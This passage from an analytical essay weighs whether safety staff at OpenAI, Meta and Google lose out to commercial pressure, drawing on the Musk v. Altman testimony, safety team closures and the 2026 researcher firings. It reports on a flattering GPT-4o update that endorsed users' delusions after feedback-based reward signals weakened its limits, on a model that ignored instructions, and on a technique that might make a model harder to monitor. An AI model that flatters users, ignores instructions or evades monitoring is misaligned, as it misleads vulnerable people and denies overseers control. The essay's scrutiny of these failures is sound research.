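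*Safetywashing* also gives an example of work that suits both motives. It describes scalable oversight as popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not with most other AI researchers. Yet experiments on scalable oversight often use the benchmarks QuALITY and GPQA, and models that score higher on these also make better products.

### Safety and ethics in the wider field

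If company research is narrow, the field that trains its researchers could be the cause. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that this field is much more varied than its reputation suggests. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, where a model fails on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI system not letting people correct it.

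Extinction was not the main subject of peer-reviewed safety research. But the search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which engineers routinely use for systems that cope with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers about those systems. It also missed most preprints and all forum posts, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together is less encouraging. They emphasise that a few people connect the two fields, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. This is weak evidence of separation, because most networks depend on a few well-connected people, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Their better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics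 pairs were linked by five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Co-authorship doesn't show whether people read each other's work. A follow-up study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), examined 3,555 ethics and safety papers up to July 2025, this time including preprints from prominent safety laboratories. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as disengaged. The other field went unmentioned in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

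Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but they measured only whether papers discussed it. Someone writing about a flaw in image recognition may have no reason to mention ethics research. Researchers in both fields do study whose values an AI system should follow, and both groups worry about opaque models and unreliable benchmarks.

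The type of evidence differs too. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. None of these studies gives separate figures for company staff, so they can show what recruits have probably learned but not how safety teams use it.

### Reports published with new models

Strauss and his co-authors excluded system cards, where companies often report their tests for harm. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers such reporting. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the level of detail on seven subjects, including bias, hate speech and other sensitive content, privacy, and environmental impact. A subject scored 0 if the report left it out and 3 if readers could properly understand the test and its result.

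Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. The gap is partly due to the method. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, while a developer scored zero for every subject it omitted, so comparisons between developers are more informative.

Anthropic, which has ties to effective altruism, had an average score for bias of 1.22. That was lower than Google (2.0), Meta (1.5) and OpenAI (1.47), as we would expect if fear of extinction made companies neglect bias. But it was far higher than the French company Mistral (0.27) and China's Z.ai (0.29), which critics don't usually associate with effective altruism. Ideology might explain some of the gap between Anthropic and Google, but it can't explain why Mistral reported so little. Mistral's smaller budget might be the reason.

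Changes over time support the same conclusion. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its early Llama models, but only vaguely in its latest report. During those years its chief AI scientist was Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The score for reporting on bias also fell for most of that period, but it rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the final quarter, so that trend is less certain.

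Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that firms left out environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees attributed partly to the damage an offensive chatbot can do to a company's reputation. These reasons are commercial, but an interviewee also said that developers were downplaying bias because of "the current political climate", a motive distinct from both profit and beliefs about extinction.

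Companies may also stay silent out of legal caution. Detailed records of how people use a chatbot could reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, and anyone suing the company would want to see them. In that case, staff would study the harm but keep the results inside the company. One interviewee did describe evaluations as a way for companies to make decisions suited to their own tolerance for risk, which doesn't require publishing anything. But if some evaluations never run without a business reason, fear of lawsuits can't fully explain the silence. It also doesn't explain why university researchers, who had no product to defend, wrote nothing about addiction to chatbots, although they had no access to the companies' usage records.

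### Work that never becomes a paper

A company can also have good reasons to keep safety research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments build better models, or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Sometimes staff don't want to write a paper. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research would help attackers. Interpretability may therefore take up less of the companies' effort than its 24% of papers suggests, and robustness more than its 13%.

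AI companies seem to be growing more secretive. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Google's earlier conflict with Timnit Gebru over a paper on the harms of language models raised the more serious possibility that a company might try to stop criticism of its own technology.

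A low count is therefore weak evidence that nobody is doing the work. Staff who investigate fraud or respond to users in crisis may never publish, and OpenAI put its tests of Astra for self-harm and emotional reliance in a system card. Papers also don't show how many people or how much computing power the research took. The counts are better evidence of what companies are willing to discuss in public. That matters because outsiders can't check or build on research they never see.

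The counts are also out of date. Silva and Oduro's, published in November 2026, covers conferences only up to 2025, and the others stop in 2025 or earlier. None includes work published after the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's first Critical rating, either of which could have moved safety staff onto different work.

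## Disputes over catastrophic risk at OpenAI

Reports of particular disputes can show who won when a safety team and its managers wanted different things, which publication counts can't. Such reports can establish that something happened and how, but not how often it happens. A resignation makes the news, but a safety researcher talking a manager into another week of testing doesn't. If safety staff won nine arguments out of ten and only those who lost talked to reporters, every public case would be a defeat for safety staff.

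Former employees also speak more freely than current ones, but they may have a grievance, shares in the company or a job at a competitor. Sworn testimony is better in some ways, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and can be questioned by the other side's lawyers. *Musk v. Altman* produced a good deal of it about OpenAI. In that lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders.

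But the lawyers asked their questions to win a case, and OpenAI's handling of danger was a side issue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. The jurors were deciding Musk's claims, so their verdict doesn't settle who told the truth about safety. Musk wasn't an obvious ally of safety staff either. One OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety.

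### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned to the job within five days. Witnesses have since described a more complicated dispute than the one many people saw, between those who feared AI and those who wanted to sell it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a director, assembled much of the case against Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had written at the independent directors' request. It began with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he believed Altman would find a way to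 make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. At the trial, Sutskever testified that such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely as one such goal, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Two other directors gave similar reasons. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley linked this more directly to safety, saying that the board doubted whether it had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On this account, the directors no longer trusted Altman, who controlled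 the information they needed to judge future models, and this concern didn't require them to believe that any particular model was dangerous.

The most specific safety allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced that November. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board couldn't accept this, if true, even if the model proved safe.

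Sutskever's memo included the matter, but he said in the deposition that he had heard about it from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. He never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Most or all of the memo's screenshots also came from Murati. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

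Altman denied under oath that he had been dishonest. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. After his return, OpenAI's new directors had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. It is compatible with McCauley's testimony, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to a product, and still be unable to oversee safety afterwards.

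The dismissal failed because the board couldn't run the company without its staff, most of whom threatened to leave. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. He disagreed, and signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted the company to survive. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he described the board as inexperienced and the process as rushed. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

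A lawyer for OpenAI used Sutskever's deposition to suggest that the directors had acted for a network. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and about its co-founder Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever then described a call the directors held with Dario and Daniela Amodei the weekend after Altman's dismissal. They discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

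The merger talks are the best evidence that a shared outlook influenced the crisis, because the directors considered handing OpenAI to a company built around the fear of catastrophe. But the talks came after Altman's dismissal, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company, so they don't show that the outlook caused it. Altman's critics were also less united than a disciplined faction would have been. The case against him came largely from Sutskever and Murati, yet Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the merger. He also said he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board after she published an article praising Anthropic in October 2023.

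Sutskever's testimony is fairly credible because he had little to gain from damaging OpenAI. Reuters reports that his stake was worth about $7 billion, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. However, he runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Silicon UK reports that the team published its first results in December, in a paper describing a method that might let people supervise such systems.

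The promise was large, but it was worded so loosely that an executive and a researcher could honestly disagree about whether OpenAI was keeping it. It applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing fast. If OpenAI had 100 units that month, the team's share was 20. If the total then doubled three times, to 800 units, those 20 would be only 2.5% of it. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get its full share every year or have to spread it over four years.

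Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his own departure. A few days later he wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into other research groups.

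Leike knew better than almost anyone what his team had asked for and received. He also gave up his job when he went public, though he soon joined Anthropic, where criticizing OpenAI did him no harm. But he gave no figures, so we can't tell from his post alone how far short of 20% the team fell. Altman did not dispute the complaint in his reply, which lends it some support, but he did not admit to any particular broken promise.

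The dispute over computing power is more informative than the quarrel over words. The Superalignment team, which wanted to study how to control advanced AI, had public support from OpenAI's leaders and one of the company's founders in charge, but it still had trouble getting chips for its experiments. Product staff needed the same chips to serve paying customers. Meyer reports that Murati had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, so this competition wasn't confined to Superalignment.

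News coverage often treated Sutskever's exit as part of the same protest. In his deposition, however, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that he thought would suit a new company better. His account may be incomplete, but it is a reason not to count every safety researcher's departure as evidence of neglect. People also leave AI companies because investors will fund their own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described several departures as part of a pattern. Fortune (2024) reports that he suspected many of his former colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered appropriate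 to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

If Kokotajlo is right about publication, commercial interests had begun to affect the safety research that outsiders could see. But he had lost confidence in the company by then. His claim could be tested fairly by comparing a few drafts with the published versions and finding out who asked for each change.

### The AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

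Later in 2024, OpenAI closed another safety team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, left that October. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified about it in May 2026 as a witness for Musk.

According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell said the team worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control most AI capability. She had watched OpenAI shift its focus from research towards commercial products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Team members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work.

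OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's position makes sense if a company has to build the most advanced models to make them safe, because customers' money then pays for safety research too. But if some of the most useful work is analysis that needs few chips, Campbell's position makes sense.

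Campbell's testimony is first-hand about her own job but less reliable about the wider reorganisation. According to the newspaper, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment, but the company had already disbanded Superalignment in May. Campbell or the reporter may have conflated two events.

OpenAI's Preparedness team kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the closure of AGI Readiness doesn't prove that the company cared less about catastrophic risk as a whole. But test results help OpenAI justify a release to customers and officials, whereas a study of the danger that a few AI companies will become too powerful might lead to the conclusion that OpenAI itself is part of the problem. A commercially captured company would cut that kind of study first, though a manager without that motive might also cut it because nobody could say when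 it would be finished.

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to make sure that the development of AGI served the company's mission to benefit humanity. The team had seven people, and OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". Achiam became the company's chief futurist.

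This case is the weakest evidence of a dispute, because Achiam, who was in charge, described an orderly end. He still worked for OpenAI, so he had reason to be polite, but projects also end without disputes. The closure mainly shows how fragile such groups are. A company that relies on a team of seven to check its direction can close that team with one decision, without having to win an argument first.

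### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three employees, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak as the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that audited the incident, and Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

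OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports. On 8 October, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The next day, the company responded that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

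The researchers' own accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.
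- Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. He said that he discussed this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents outside. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

If Wang described the stated reason accurately, her case had little to do with METR. The company may have had separate reasons for the three dismissals and announced them together. If so, it would be misleading to describe all three as retaliation or all three as responses to leaking.

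OpenAI called its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff were developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went on, because OpenAI had never conducted one like it. The policies could settle much of this dispute. OpenAI has a strong case if a written rule in force at the time specified what Korbak could give METR and he broke it, but a weak one if the rule came later or managers had approved similar exchanges before.

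The role of METR is also unclear. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats the Journal's report that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) likewise lists work with an outside evaluator among the alleged violations. But when OpenAI spoke to Forlini a week later, it didn't link the firings to its communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the company cited such a link when it gave him the reason for his firing.

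OpenAI did not say publicly which documents the researchers mishandled, who received them, or what harm followed. The letter mentions rumours inside the company about a shared "board-level memo", and the three say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor, and say it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, including employees' privacy, but outsiders then have to choose between a general accusation and a detailed denial by people who want to clear their names.

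Close contact with outsiders is a more plausible explanation for the firings than public criticism of the company. To audit an AI company, an organisation like METR needs information that the company would normally keep secret, so the employee who deals with the auditor can easily break a confidentiality rule while doing the job well. All three had posted about AI's dangers in September, but Korbak wrote that he was glad he was allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". In July, hundreds of his colleagues had signed a petition about the pace of AI research with the company's approval.

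OpenAI had fired safety researchers for alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. Silicon UK noted that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Two sets of firings make it easier to suspect that OpenAI treats safety researchers unfairly, but these researchers also have unusual reasons to share confidential work with outsiders. To judge whether the treatment is unfair, someone would have to know how OpenAI handles product staff who share similar information, for instance with a customer or an investor.

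The three researchers asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to stop reducing people's ability to monitor its models. They also asked it to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to limit METR's work. METR's future access will therefore be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than another statement about trust.

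### Which claim of capture fits

These disputes are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety staff have captured OpenAI. In 2023, directors worried about safety used their legal authority to remove the chief executive, and lost their seats. In the later cases, executives decided how much computing power a team got, who stayed on it and whether to disband it. Safety staff may well have won other arguments that nobody reported. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model that September because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. But product staff could have reached the same decision, since a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product.

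Commercial pressure explains more, particularly the trouble over chips and the closing of a team whose research had no obvious buyer. But Leike, Campbell and Kokotajlo didn't give in to it; they disagreed with OpenAI and left. The three researchers fired in October say they lost their jobs for putting safety first, although OpenAI denies the connection. If the pressure distorted anyone's judgement, it was that of colleagues who stayed, and most of what the public knows about them comes from people who had left. These cases are mainly evidence that OpenAI was losing the people who objected.

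The ideological claim also has some support, because most of these people's disputes were about catastrophic risk. But OpenAI had hired them to work on that, and their concerns were broader than extinction. In his public explanation, Leike listed societal impact among the subjects that deserved more effort, and Campbell's team worried about corporate power. To establish the claim, a critic would need a case in which staff like these could easily have prevented harm to ordinary users but did not.

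## Disputes over harm to users at OpenAI, Meta and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, although some of the company's testers had felt that something was wrong. OpenAI was well able to test for flattery, since its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The case therefore comes closer than the disputes over catastrophic risk to showing that a company neglected a harm it could easily have prevented. We also know a lot about it because OpenAI published an explanation within days and reporters later interviewed many of its staff.

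### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. To train an update, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

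OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

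The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried out each new version in a "vibe check". A team member said that one version, HH, felt off. It was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was never included in the formal test results. In that case, the people who approved the release may have heard only that the model seemed slightly strange.

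OpenAI released HH on 25 April because the test users liked it, and a week later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because testers have hunches about many versions and a company that stopped for every one would release very little. OpenAI has less excuse here because its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, yet it had no release test for it.

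Users complained almost at once. When a user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that this flattery could be dangerous when it fuelled someone's anger or encouraged an impulsive decision. On Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It added that one default personality couldn't suit all its 500 million weekly users. That is a fair point about tone, but a chatbot that endorses a delusion is a problem whatever the user prefers.

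The version OpenAI restored, GG, was also too flattering, as Altman publicly acknowledged. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Keeping GG was a more deliberate trade-off than releasing HH, because the company now knew about the problem. HH was in use for only about four days, so it can't explain most of the harm that the reporters describe. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

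Staff didn't divide neatly into safety and product camps over HH, and neither account describes a safety team that objected and was overruled. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, which is product work as much as safety work. The formal safety tests didn't flag a problem because they mainly checked whether the model helped malicious users or gave bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

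OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user metrics looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' judgement more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It also admitted that it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it already tracked.

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found that it was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting results on emotional reliance among under-18s in Astra's system card. OpenAI would find it hardest to keep its promise to block releases if users loved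 a model that testers distrusted.

### Why a gain in use is easier to see than a harm

Model Behavior had only an impression to set against the numbers cited by the people who wanted to release HH. OpenAI hadn't always judged its work by how much people used it. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Colleagues who were used to impressive demonstrations asked why that mattered. Two years later, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

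A company can miss a rare harm in an A/B test even when looking for it. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. If an A/B test gave an old version to 10,000 people and a new one to another 10,000, about 7 people in the first group would show such signs. If the new version raised the rate by half, the second group would have 10 or 11, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. If the new version also raised the share of people who return the next day from 50% to 52%, 200 more people would return, almost three times the typical variation due to chance. The company would notice that gain but miss the harm, which would affect 280,000 more people once everyone had the new version.

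In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but they didn't yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

A rise in use can also be a warning sign. In 2024, people who tested a humanlike voice mode told the chatbot that they would miss it. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at MIT to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But it does mean that a company can't take growing use as proof that its users are better off. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often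 does, but people also return more when they become more dependent on the chatbot.

Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI released the safer model. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI could also estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis, so it could set a target for reducing that number too, which would give safety staff a figure to defend when product staff brought theirs.

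### Adult content

OpenAI's staff argued about intimate chatbots long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, an app called Replika used the company's technology to create artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

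OpenAI had less to lose by being cautious in 2021, when it had no popular chatbot of its own. In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote rules and safeguards for OpenAI's products, told colleagues she opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to TechSpot, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, Futurism reports. The timing looks suspicious, but the complaint could still be genuine. It would help to know what OpenAI's investigators found and how the company has handled similar complaints against people who supported its plans.

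Like Beiermeister, OpenAI's hand-picked advisory council on wellbeing opposed the plan. It did so unanimously in January, according to The Decoder. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

Two months later, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The system for guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

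This time OpenAI dropped its product plan, but warnings about harm to users may not have been the reason. The company was ready to overrule its advisers in January and abandoned the plan in March, after investors had complained and engineers had run into trouble. In the same week it announced that it would close its video app, Sora, which used a lot of computing power and earned little, so it may have been cutting consumer experiments that didn't make money. The warnings could still have contributed indirectly, since investors had good reason to fear another lawsuit.

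### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, but internal documents later projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the week the tests began. She had spent two years there working on how to build and price models and on early safety policies.

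In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next, Hitzig wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral. ChatGPT costs a lot to run, and ads can keep it available to people who can't pay. But she worried that advertisers could manipulate users by exploiting what they had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts. Users had confided in it partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She expected OpenAI to follow its own rules at first, then weaken them as it came to depend on the revenue, as Facebook had done with its early privacy promises.

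OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels advertisements clearly and keeps them visually separate from the answers. Free-tier users can opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. These rules protect the answers, but they don't resolve Hitzig's main concern, because OpenAI also says it uses the topic of a conversation and the user's past chats to choose advertisements.

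Hitzig's essay is a prediction and gives no evidence that the advertisements had hurt anyone. If OpenAI misses a revenue target and still keeps its rules, that will count against the prediction. Hitzig also proposes ways to make the rules harder to change, such as an independent board with binding power over how the company uses conversations for advertising. Such a board would take the decision away from both product and safety staff.

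### Meta's chatbot rules

Internal Meta documents that leaked in August 2025 showed that the company's written rules had permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*. The rules also let the chatbots produce racist arguments as long as the language wasn't explicitly dehumanising.

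This differs from the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI's tests missed a behaviour that its own rules discouraged. A model that followed Meta's rules could still have harmed a child, and better tests of the model could not have fixed that. The most useful evidence would be drafts of the rules, the names of those who approved them and any objections from safety staff. If safety staff approved the rules without complaint, that would be better evidence of capture than if managers had overruled their objections.

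A year later, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years with 51 attorneys general, who alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively. The case concerns social networks, not chatbots, and the settlement doesn't require Meta to admit wrongdoing, so it proves little about what safety staff told their managers. It does show that harm to users can eventually cost a company money. But the settlement came years after the product decisions, and the managers who gained from the extra use may have moved on.

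### Google's ethics and responsibility teams

Google's best-known dispute began with a research paper. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's work on ethical AI until Gebru left in 2020 and Mitchell in 2021. According to Voss, managers ordered Gebru to retract the paper's findings, she refused, and her job then ended "under disputed circumstances". Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers protested, calling Google's actions censorship to protect its business.

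If the protesters were right, this was a direct case of commercial capture, since language models were important to Google and the paper was about their harms. But a company can also object to a paper because its reviewers think the work is poor. Comparing the reviewers' comments on Gebru's paper with their comments on papers of similar quality that made the company's technology look good could show which explanation is right. Either way, her opponents in this dispute were managers, and there is no sign that researchers worried about extinction were involved.

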